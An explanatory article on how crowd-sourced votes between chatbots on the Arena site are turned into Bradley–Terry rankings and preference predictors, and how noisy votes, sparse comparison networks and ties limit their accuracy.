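# Noise and Sparsity in Crowd-Sourced Votes on Language Models, and How They Limit Preference Predictors

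## How votes between language models are collected and used for prediction

A preference predictor is a statistical model that estimates which of two answers, or which of two large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), a person will prefer. It learns from votes, which people cast by reading two answers to the same request and picking one. Researchers and companies use these votes to rank models, build routers, and train reward models. A router decides which model should handle a request before any answer is written. A reward model scores finished answers in place of human judges while a new chatbot is being trained.

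The best-known public source of votes is Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened as Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. About a week later, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gave a first ranking of nine models, based on about 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the site's method. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website under the name LMArena. *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) presented the move as making the project independent of LMSYS, the research collective that had run it. The project became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

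On November 22, 2026, Arena's leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). In its announcements, the company also reports more than 82 million votes, but that figure is for the whole platform, which also ranks systems that make images, video and websites (Arena, 2026).

### One battle, from prompt to vote

The site supplies no prompts, so a battle begins when a visitor writes one, such as "Write an SQL query that lists customers who have never placed an order" (SQL is the standard language for querying databases). The site then draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. A visitor who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models and vote later.

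The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by users who already know the names do not count towards the ranking. Conversations sometimes reveal which model is answering, so Chiang and colleagues also used keywords such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" to filter out such conversations.

After a vote, the visitor can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round as context, according to the notes for LMArena's (2025) release of 140,000 conversations. About 70% of the votes in the period covered by the release came from the first round of a conversation. The rest compare models that are continuing a text partly written by other models. One visitor's session ran to 118 votes.

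Voters are unpaid and aren't told what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because a consistent grading scale is hard to impose on thousands of strangers, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more. LMArena presents the arrangement as a strength, since people who vote out of interest, on questions they care about, have a reason to read the answers. The drawback is that the site has little control over who votes, what they vote on, or how carefully they do it.

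Other projects have copied the format. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four options to compare ten chatbots that AI agents had trained. Of the 1,291 votes accepted in the first stage, 1,003 named a winner, 159 were ties and 129 said that both answers were bad. Anyone who trains a predictor has to decide what to do with the votes that named no winner, which were more than a fifth of the total.

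### From votes to scores

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each competitor one score, written $\xi$ below, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Leaderboards stretch the scores onto a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

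$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, since $1/(1 + 10^{-100/400})$ is about 0.64. The gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are far smaller. In November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, which gives the leader a 51% chance of winning. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, the leader's chance rises to 78%, so the small model should still win more than one vote in five.

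These percentages are expected shares of the vote, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) spelled out this convention, and Huang and colleagues extend it to "both are bad". Since May 2025, Arena's default scores have also adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers, so the percentages apply to two answers that are alike in style.

Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. In its 2025 data release, LMArena fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older language model, at 1,114 points.

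The site started out with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust both players' numbers after every game and give recent games more weight. That makes sense for a chess player who is improving. A language model usually stays the same from one vote to the next, and the site has the full history of votes, so in December 2023 LMSYS switched to fitting all votes at once, in no particular order, and got noticeably steadier ratings. (The assumption can fail: companies sometimes change a model behind an unchanged name.)

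The Bradley–Terry model also makes predictions for pairs of language models that have never been compared. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 points above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time. Ranking hundreds of models would be impractical without this kind of inference. However, it relies on the strong assumption that a single number captures everything relevant about a language model, so one that writes excellent SQL and terrible poetry gets the same score for both.

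### Three kinds of predictor

The leaderboard is itself a preference predictor, and the crudest one, since its only input is the names of the two models. Predictors that use more of each battle fall into two groups, depending on whether they need the answers. For the SQL battle above, with an invented Model X as A, an invented Model Y as B, and a vote for A, the training records would look like this:

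| Predictor | Input | Training record |
|---|---|---|
| Single leaderboard | Names of the two models | Model X; Model Y; A won |
| Prompt-only predictor | The prompt and the two names | "Write an SQL query…"; Model X; Model Y; A won |
| Answer-reading predictor | The prompt and both answers | "Write an SQL query…"; full text of answer A; full text of answer B; A won |

The first row is almost literal. The example code in *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's rankings, loads three columns from the released data, which give the two models' names and the winner, and computes a leaderboard from those alone. Its forecast for Model X against Model Y is therefore the same whether the visitor asks for a database query or a sonnet.

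One could fix this by fitting a separate leaderboard for each kind of request, but the votes run out quickly. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, point out that SQL questions make up only 0.6% of the prompts. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so an SQL leaderboard would have to wait for around a million votes in total. Their alternative is a prompt-only predictor. They take a language model, remove the part that produces words, and replace it with a layer that produces one score per competitor. The network reads a prompt $z$ and returns a whole list of scores $\theta(z)$, which go into the same formula as before:

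$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta(z)_A - \theta(z)_B)}}$$

If the network has learned something about prompts, a vote on one database question can inform the forecast for another, and no one has to draw up categories in advance. A network that returned the same list for every prompt would only reproduce the ordinary leaderboard. Frick and colleagues trained on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. Routers need this type of predictor because they must choose a model before any model has answered. Some routers, such as the earlier RouteLLM, use a simpler predictor because they only choose between one strong model and one weak one. Arena now runs its own router, Max, which it built using more than five million votes.

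Prediction is easier when the predictor reads the answers. If answer A contains a broken query, an answer-reading predictor can detect it, whereas a prompt-only predictor can at best estimate how often Model X breaks queries of that sort. LMSYS (2024) offered $100,000 in prizes for the best answer-reading predictors in a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, and released more than 55,000 conversations with their votes as training data. Reward models also read the answers. They score each answer separately, and the difference between two scores again yields a probability.

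A reward model scores answers without being told which model wrote them, as Frick and colleagues note, so it can judge a newly released chatbot. A leaderboard or a prompt-only predictor that scores models by name cannot rate a new model until it has received votes. Because answer-reading and prompt-only predictors use different information, higher accuracy from an answer-reading predictor does not show that it is better built.

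### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of battles in which the predictor's favoured model won. Ties have no winner, so researchers either drop them or treat them as a separate outcome to predict.

Accuracy ignores how sure the predictor was. Log loss takes that into account. For one battle, let $p$ be the probability that the predictor gave to A, and let $h$ be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The loss is

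$$\ell(h,p) = -\big(h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)\big)$$

which is just the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is better. Suppose the predictor gave its favourite 80% in each of those five battles. Each of the four correct calls costs $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, the miss costs $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, and the average is 0.50. A second predictor with the same favourites but 99% confidence in each pays almost nothing for its four successes and 4.61 for its one failure, an average of 0.93. Tossing a coin, or saying 50% every time, costs 0.69. So the second predictor is right four times in five and still does worse than a coin on this measure.

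Most of these predictors also minimise log loss in training. A fair test uses votes held out of training, and Frick and colleagues set aside 41,507 of them. The lowest achievable log loss depends on how evenly matched the models are. Where one model truly wins 64% of the time, a leaderboard with perfect scores gets 64% accuracy and a log loss of 0.65, barely below the 0.69 from a coin flip. A modest result may therefore reflect evenly matched models more than a bad predictor. Log loss also depends on the number of possible outcomes. A blind guess among all four voting options has a log loss of 1.39, so results from two-outcome and four-outcome tests are not directly comparable.

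### What is wrong with the votes

Three weaknesses limit what a predictor can learn from this data. First, the votes are noisy. Another visitor, or the same visitor on another day, could easily have voted differently on the same two answers. Second, the votes are sparse and unevenly spread across pairs of models. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so an equal split would leave about 102 votes per pair, and at a share of 0.6%, fewer than one of those would concern SQL. Third, some prompts hardly test the models. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that 2.1% of the prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 were some version of "hi".

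"Noise" can mean either annotator noise or disagreement. Annotator noise consists of votes that do not reflect the voter's considered judgement, because the voter skimmed, guessed or clicked the wrong button. To reduce it, Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and ignored browsers whose votes mostly failed that test. With some further filtering, they discarded 394 of 1,685 votes. Disagreement occurs even when voters read carefully, and LMArena tells users, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" For example, one visitor may want only the SQL query while another wants it explained line by line, so they vote for different answers.

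More careful voting would remove the noise from random clicks but not the real disagreement between voters. The two also affect a predictor differently. If 70% of careful voters favour answer A, then 70% is the correct forecast for a randomly chosen careful voter, and the predictor should learn that the other 30% differ. If one voter in five then clicks at random, the recorded share for A drops to 66%, and a predictor that fits the votes perfectly will understate people's actual preference for A.

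The released data doesn't show whether a vote reflects carelessness or taste, because each row holds a single vote, cast by the person who wrote the prompt. Comparing rows helps little, since prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the 2025 release that lists 128,287 comparisons among 53 models. Separating carelessness from taste requires a second opinion on the same two answers, so researchers have asked experts to judge some battles again.

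## What statistics predicts about noisy votes and thin coverage

Some effects of bad votes, and of spreading votes over thousands of pairs, can be calculated without rejudging any battles.

### Votes that flip at random

The simplest description of annotator noise is that a fixed share of votes, written $\eta$, lands on the wrong answer, whatever the prompt, the voter or the models. Let $p$ be the share of careful voters who prefer A. The votes recorded for A then come from two sources: preferences for A that survived, and preferences for B that flipped. Adding the two gives

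$$p_{\text{rec}} = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)p$$

A random click picks the wrong answer half the time, so if one voter in five clicks at random, $\eta$ is 0.1. If 75% of careful voters prefer A, the site will record 70%, and A's lead on the leaderboard's scale will shrink from about 191 points to 147. Leads shrink most in lopsided pairs. A true 95% becomes 86%, which cuts a lead of about 510 points to 315, while an even pair stays even. When $\eta$ is 0.1, no model can show a long-run win rate above 90%, however bad its opponent.

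Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best possible DPO fit to flipped votes reproduces the formula above exactly.

If $\eta$ is known, we can recover the true share from the recorded one, since $p = (p_{\text{rec}} - \eta)/(1 - 2\eta)$. But a pair's votes alone are not enough to determine $\eta$, because a recorded 70% could come from a true 70% with no flips or a true 75% with one flip in ten. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory and in practice picks one by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping whichever works best on held-out data.

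Flips also make each vote less informative. Suppose careful voters prefer A by a small margin, so that $p = \tfrac12 + \delta$. After flips the recorded margin is only $(1-2\eta)\delta$, while the random scatter in a share of $n$ votes stays at about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the recorded margin to reach two standard errors, the pair needs

$$n = \frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2\,\delta^2}$$

Without flips, a 52% preference takes 2,500 votes to establish by this standard. With $\eta = 0.1$ it takes about 3,900, or 1.56 times as many. The multiplier is 2.8 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 25 at $\eta = 0.4$, and at $\eta = 0.5$ the votes contain no information. So a large site can tolerate mild random noise, at least for ranking.

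### The ceiling on accuracy

Now take a predictor that knows the exact probability of a vote for A in every battle. It still doesn't know who will turn up to vote. Its best call is always the favourite, which wins with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, so its expected accuracy is the average of that quantity over the test battles:

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

No predictor can expect to beat one that has the same information and always picks the more likely winner. If voters split 75–25 on half the battles and 55–45 on the other half, the highest expected accuracy is 65%. If one vote in ten is flipped at random, the splits become 70–30 and 54–46, and the highest expected accuracy falls to 62%.

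The ceiling also depends on the predictor's inputs. Suppose Model X writes broken code half the time on some type of query, and voters choose it 90% of the time when the code works and 20% when it doesn't. A predictor that reads the answers and can tell whether the code works can be right at most 85% of the time. One that reads only the prompt can do no better than always picking Model X, which is right 55% of the time.

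A predictor that has learned every probability exactly can still have an accuracy of only 62%. Its errors are the battles that the less popular answer won, outcomes to which it correctly gave a 30% or 46% chance. An overconfident predictor with the same favourites also scores 62%, so that score doesn't show that a predictor's probabilities are right.

Some researchers avoid this ceiling by defining accuracy differently. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use simulations, where they know the true scores, to count how often a predictor puts two answers in their true order. Both predictors above would score 100% on that measure. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures agreement with individual votes or with an underlying order.

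When the test votes are noisy too, log loss can give a slightly worse score to the predictor that better describes people's judgement. Take the pair where 75% of careful voters prefer A and the site records 70%. A predictor that predicts 75%, the correct share for careful voters, has an expected log loss of 0.617, while one that predicts 70% has an expected log loss of 0.611.

### Errors that follow a pattern

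Random flips shrink the gaps between models' recorded win rates, but the models stay in the same order as long as $\eta$ is below one half.

*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) calls this property order preservation and studies it when the error rate depends on the true label. For example, suppose that voters who prefer the left-hand answer misclick one time in five, while voters who prefer the right-hand one never do. Every left-hand win rate falls by a fifth, so the win rates stay in the same order. But a left-hand answer that 52% of voters prefer now gets only 42% of the votes, so it appears to lose.

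Errors are more troublesome when their rate depends on the prompt, because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of all battles involve long documents, on which careful voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and half involve short questions, on which they prefer A only 35% of the time, so A leads overall with 52.5%. But voters skim the long documents and pick the wrong model in 30% of those battles. The site then records 58% for A on documents and 35% on questions, an average of 46.5%, which puts B in the lead.

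In this example, the right model is still the favourite for each kind of prompt. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows more generally that when the error rate varies from case to case, a classifier that is optimal on the noisy labels is also optimal on the clean ones. This holds only if the classifier's inputs include the features that drive the errors. A predictor that can distinguish documents from questions would meet that condition here, unlike a leaderboard that pools all prompts. The same reversal can happen when careless voters favour particular kinds of prompt.

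Style can reverse the ranking of two models even within a single kind of prompt. Suppose 45% of careful voters prefer model A to model B, but A writes longer answers, and one voter in five picks the longer answer without reading. A's recorded share is then $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2$, or 56%. Collecting more votes only makes the 56% more precise. A predictor trained on these votes will learn to favour length, and it will score well on test votes with the same bias.

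### How many votes each pair gets

Even if every vote were careful, there might be too few of them. Among 64 models there are $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ pairs, so 65,000 votes average about 32 per pair. With 32 votes, a model's share near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/32}$, or about 9 percentage points, so an even split has a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 67%.

Frick and colleagues' 130 models form 8,385 pairs, so 1.5 million votes average about 179 per pair, which gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. That error is still large compared with the gaps people care about. By the two-standard-error rule, it would take about 10,000 votes between Arena's top two models alone to establish the leader's 51% preference.

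Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that votes are spread evenly over the pairs and that each vote is an independent opinion. Real votes are spread unevenly, and a visitor who votes 118 times in one session probably supplies fewer than 118 independent opinions.

### Pairs that have never met

Leaderboards get by on so few votes per pair because the Bradley–Terry model uses indirect evidence. If A and B have never met but both have met C, the difference between their scores is

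$$\xi_A - \xi_B = (\xi_A - \xi_C) - (\xi_B - \xi_C)$$

When two models are compared only through a third, the variances of the two comparisons add. For an evenly matched pair with $n$ votes, the estimated score difference has a variance of about $4/n$. Suppose A and B each have 100 votes against C, evenly split. Each comparison contributes 0.04, so the variance for A against B is 0.08, and the 95% interval for A's win rate against B runs from about 36% to 64%. With 100 evenly split direct votes between A and B, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%. Matching that precision through C takes 200 votes for each comparison, or 400 in all.

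Indirect evidence becomes powerful when there are many routes. If A and B each have 100 even votes against ten different opponents, the interval narrows to about 46% to 54%, although A and B have still never met. The arithmetic is that of electrical resistors. Each compared pair acts like a resistor of size $4/n$, resistors along one route add up, and parallel routes reduce the total. The effective resistance between two models in this network is the variance of their estimated score difference. (A vote between badly mismatched models counts for less. At a 95% win rate it carries about a fifth of the information.)

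Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that with many votes on every compared pair, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the network's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. A bound for individual pairs came from Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. With $m$ models, and with high probability for all pairs at once, the error in a score difference is at most of the order of

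$$\sqrt{R_{AB}\,\log m} \;+\; \frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

Here $R_{AB}$ is the effective resistance between A and B, and $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole network is. $\lambda_2$ is small when only a few votes connect one part of the network to another. The bound leaves out a constant, so it shows how the error scales but not its size in points. It assumes that the true scores stay within a fixed range and that the network is reasonably well connected.

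In a well-connected network where each pair has met at most once, Han and colleagues also show that $R_{AB}$ is close to $1/d_A + 1/d_B$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of opponents that A and B have met. The standard error for a pair therefore depends mostly on how many votes each model has in total, and hardly on whether the two have met. For 64 evenly matched models with 65,000 evenly spread votes, using the whole network cuts the standard error from 9 points to about 1.6. For 130 models and 1.5 million votes, it falls from 3.7 points to about 0.5.

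The shape of the network can undo much of this gain. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived bounds on the lowest total squared error that any estimation method can guarantee across all scores, whatever the true scores are. The table gives their results for $m$ models and $N$ votes, omitting constants. The last column applies the resistor arithmetic to 64 evenly matched models and 65,000 votes, spread evenly over the pairs that each network allows.

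| Network | Which pairs meet | Bound on total squared error | Standard error for the worst-placed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All of them | $m^2/N$ | 1.6 points |
| Star | Every model meets one central model | $m^2/N$ | 2.2 points |
| Barbell | All pairs within two halves, one pair across | Between $m^3/N$ and $m^4/N$ | 6.6 points |
| Path | Each model meets only its neighbours in a chain | Between $m^3/N$ and $m^4/N$ | 12.4 points |

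The star uses only 63 of the 2,016 pairs and does almost as well as the complete network, so leaving most pairs empty does little harm in itself if the Bradley–Terry model is right. The barbell covers nearly half of all pairs but does much worse, because only the roughly 65 votes on its single bridge compare one half with the other. A leaderboard could end up in a similar position if old models were mostly compared with old ones and new models with new ones.

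An ordinary test might not reveal the weakness. Shah and colleagues also measured error by weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, much as a test on held-out votes does. By that measure, the error scales as $m/N$ for every connected network. A predictor trained on a barbell can therefore score well on votes drawn from the same barbell and still be unreliable at comparing models from opposite ends.

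Very thin data can leave the scores undefined. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A new model with five wins and no losses breaks this condition, so its score goes towards infinity during fitting.

### When one score per model is the wrong description

These gains from indirect evidence depend on a single number being enough to describe each model. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. When each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

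If A and B meet 1,000 times and the other pairs meet 100 times each, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A will beat C 59% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If B and C meet 1,000 times instead, the fit ranks B first, even though voters' preferences haven't changed.

Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They also built two artificial data sets with the same closest approximation, one that fit the model and one that didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first data set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The scores converged on the same target in both.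 The second error was still falling slowly at the largest size, but more votes would not remove the part that comes from the model's form.

Random flips are enough to make the Bradley–Terry model slightly wrong for a predictor trained on the recorded votes, even if careful voters follow the model perfectly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 90% of the time. If one vote in ten is flipped at random, the site records 70%, 70% and 82%. But Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two figures imply 84.5% for the third.

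The conclusions about networks can also change without the score formula. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) assumes only that the competitors have a true order, with better ones more likely to win. A connected network then no longer guarantees the right order, even with unlimited votes. Suppose that in a star network the better model wins 60% of the time in every pairing, however large the difference in quality. If A and B each beat the central model 60% of the time, either could be the better of the two, and only direct votes between them would settle it.

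### Ties

Ties are another place where the standard model is too simple. Counting them as half-wins is enough for a ranking but gives no forecast of how often two models will tie. An older extension, the Rao–Kupper model, adds a threshold $t$. With $x$ as A's lead in score,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-t)}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{x+t}}$$

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. If $t = 0.405$, two equal models tie 20% of the time, and models 191 points apart tie 15% of the time. Any two pairs with the same gap must have the same tie rate, which isn't very plausible. Two models from the same family might tie unusually often because they write nearly the same answers.

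Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) loosened this restriction with a factored tie model in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. They had 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models, covering 3,455 of the possible pairs, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. A separate threshold for every pair would have meant too many thresholds to estimate. Instead, they gave each model a short list of numbers, called factors, and calculated each pair's threshold by combining the two models' lists. Ten factors per model raise the number of parameters from 130 to 1,419, and twenty raise it to 2,709.

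On the data used for fitting, the log loss over the three outcomes fell from 1.0095 with a single threshold to 1.0055 with ten factors and 1.0050 with twenty. Assigning equal probability to each outcome scores 1.0986. Most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of single votes when the predictor is given only the models' names, so even a much better account of ties can barely reduce it. Ameli and colleagues also report that errors in the models' overall tie rates shrank by about two orders of magnitude.

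They then fitted on 90% of the votes and tested on the rest. They measured the typical error in the predicted number of wins, losses and ties per pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. This error fell from 53 to 33 with ten factors but rose back to 53 with twenty, although the fit to the training votes had kept improving. A second measure, which counts every pair equally, didn't improve even with ten factors, so the benefit probably went to pairs with plenty of votes. The rankings barely changed across all 30 variants they tried, with any two agreeing on the order of at least about 98% of model pairs.

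### One vote per prompt

A single score also can't show that models are good at different things. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) treats a leaderboard score as an average of scores that vary with the prompt. On that view, the leaderboard's order can change when visitors ask about different things, even if the models stay the same. A prompt-only predictor avoids this problem but has a far worse shortage of votes.

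SQL makes up 0.6% of prompts, so the larger example has about one SQL vote per pair, and the smaller one has one for every five pairs. An individual prompt typically has one vote on one pair and none on the thousands of others. A single vote provides almost no information about a probability, so the predictor has to rely on votes on other prompts, under the assumption that those prompts are similar in relevant ways.

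A simple way to borrow information across prompts is to describe them by a few labels. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with ten models from LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations, whose prompts carry ten yes-or-no tags such as "Math" and "Creative Writing". Each model gets a base score plus an adjustment for every tag that applies. That makes 110 numbers to estimate, instead of one for each of the 46,080 combinations of model pair and tag pattern. The method assumes that the adjustments add up, so it predicts that a model good at maths and good at code will be good at mathematical code.

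Even with this much borrowing, many of the rankings remained uncertain. For prompts tagged only "Problem Solving", five of the ten models had 95% intervals from first to eighth place, and another had one from first to tenth. Some results were clear, such as Grok-4's first place on prompts tagged only "Specificity", where its interval contained no other rank. But the 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, so up to about five of the 100 model-and-tag intervals could miss the true rank by chance. The analysis also treats the turns of one conversation as independent comparisons, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

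Borrowing gets riskier as prompts become less typical. In a smaller example, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the scores of five older models depend on prompt length. The intervals for the models' ranks widened as prompts got longer, and in the limit every interval ran from first to fifth. The formula still ranks the models for extremely long prompts, so a router that used only the point estimates would keep choosing a "best" model without evidence.

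Predictors based on language models describe prompts with hundreds or thousands of numerical features instead of ten tags. A linear prompt-only predictor with 1,000 features needs 1,000 weights for each model. With 64 models, that is 64,000 weights, or about one vote per weight in the smaller example. With 130 models and 1.5 million votes, there are about 12 votes per weight. A linear answer-reading predictor can use the same 1,000 weights for all models, because it scores the text of an answer, not the name of the model that wrote it. Thin coverage of model pairs should therefore hurt it less.

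The number of features that matter also makes a difference. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study linear predictors of this second kind. The squared error in the predicted score differences normally grows as $d/n$, for $d$ features and $n$ votes. If only $k$ of the features affect people's choices, the best achievable rate is $k\log(d/k)/n$. With 20 relevant features out of 1,000, that would cut the votes required to about a thirteenth, leaving constants aside. ("Sparsity" in their title refers to the few relevant features, not to a shortage of votes.)

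Answer-reading predictors still need training comparisons that resemble the ones they will face. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of a connected network to these predictors by measuring connectivity, or how well the training pairs determine the score differences being tested. They trained four reward models on 10,000 pairs each, from four different data sets, and tested all of them on general instructions from the UltraFeedback data set. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2% right, while two trained on safety data got 74.0% and 74.8%. The safety data sets had larger average score gaps between answers than the fourth data set, whose model got 78.4%, but much lower connectivity to the test. The comparison covers only four data sets, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so it doesn't measure agreement with people directly.

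Better coverage helps only if the answers differ enough in quality. In the same team's simulations, choosing comparisons to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the true score gaps were large and made no difference when they were small. If every model answers "hi" about equally well, the gaps on that prompt are close to zero, and extra votes on it will do little to help a predictor rank the models.

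## How often voters and experts disagree

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS had experts rejudge 160 randomly chosen Arena battles, in which GPT-4-Turbo faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and were told to check facts carefully, for example with a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

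| | Battles against Llama-2-13B | Battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other on 10–20% of battles. LMSYS attributed this mostly to prompts without a right answer, where either response could be defended. According to LMSYS's summary, voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. LMSYS attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

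The Llama battles fit this account better than the GPT-3.5 ones. The gap averages 14.5 points for Llama but only one point for GPT-3.5, where expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

### Estimating the share of wrong votes

Both experts gave GPT-4-Turbo more wins than the voters did, which is what random flips would do to a lopsided pair. Solving the earlier flip formula for the flip rate gives

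$$\eta = \frac{p - p_{\text{rec}}}{2p - 1}$$

where $p$ is now the experts' win rate for GPT-4-Turbo and $p_{\text{rec}}$ is the voters'. Averaging the two experts gives a flip rate of about 9% for the Llama battles and 13% for the GPT-3.5 battles. Using one expert at a time gives anything from 8% to 17%. If random clicks caused all the errors, the averaged figures would mean that roughly 18% to 27% of the votes were random.

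The agreement rates give a second estimate of the share of votes flipped at random. This estimate assumes that a careful voter would agree with an expert as often as the experts agree with each other, and that random flips explain any shortfall. The same formula, with agreement rates in place of win rates, gives 18% for the Llama battles and 2% for the GPT-3.5 battles. Both methods average around 10%, but the win rates gave a higher estimate for the GPT-3.5 battles than for the Llama battles.

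The small sample is part of the problem. It is unclear from LMSYS's description whether 160 is the total number of battles or the number for each pair of models. Chance alone could shift each win-rate estimate by about 10 percentage points either way with 160 battles per pair, or by about 14 with 80.

The voters' lower win rates for GPT-4-Turbo aren't proof of carelessness. A voter might read both answers attentively, not look anything up, and prefer the one with a hidden mistake. Voters also wrote the prompts and knew what they wanted, whereas the experts had to guess. And when LMSYS used GPT-4 as a judge on the same battles, it gave GPT-4-Turbo win rates of 78.8% and 79.4%, much closer to the voters' figures than to the experts' averages, even though boredom and misclicks can't affect a program.

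All three models date from 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. The models at the top of today's leaderboard are nearly even, and voters may find the better answer harder to spot, so the 10% error rate may not apply to them.

Newer models still make many factual errors that voters could miss. In 2026, Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles, an average of about five claims per answer, and estimated that 13% were false. Models' factuality scores correlated only weakly with their scores from votes, partly for reasons other than voters missing errors. For instance, a refusal contains no false claims but usually loses.

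### Second opinions on other voting sites

*BigCodeArena* (2025) reports a similar check on a site that copied Arena's format to compare programs. Two experts with more than five years of programming experience rejudged 470 conversations, running the code and taking up to ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The average of the first two figures is also 83.2%, so the agreement method gives a flip rate of zero. Running the code may also help ordinary voters, since they can see a game crash without programming expertise.

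*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) describes a site where visitors compare animations of dots meant to move like living things. On 150 rejudged battles, the two experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time, and the public agreed with them 84% to 89% of the time. That implies a flip rate of about 7% to 12%. Tastes probably differ less over whether dots look like a person walking than over how an essay should read, so a larger share of this gap is likely to be error than it would be for essays.

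Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, reviewed 133 community votes from a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. They judged 74% of the votes clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. Only one person, who knew how the voter had voted, reviewed each vote, which probably made the reviews lenient.

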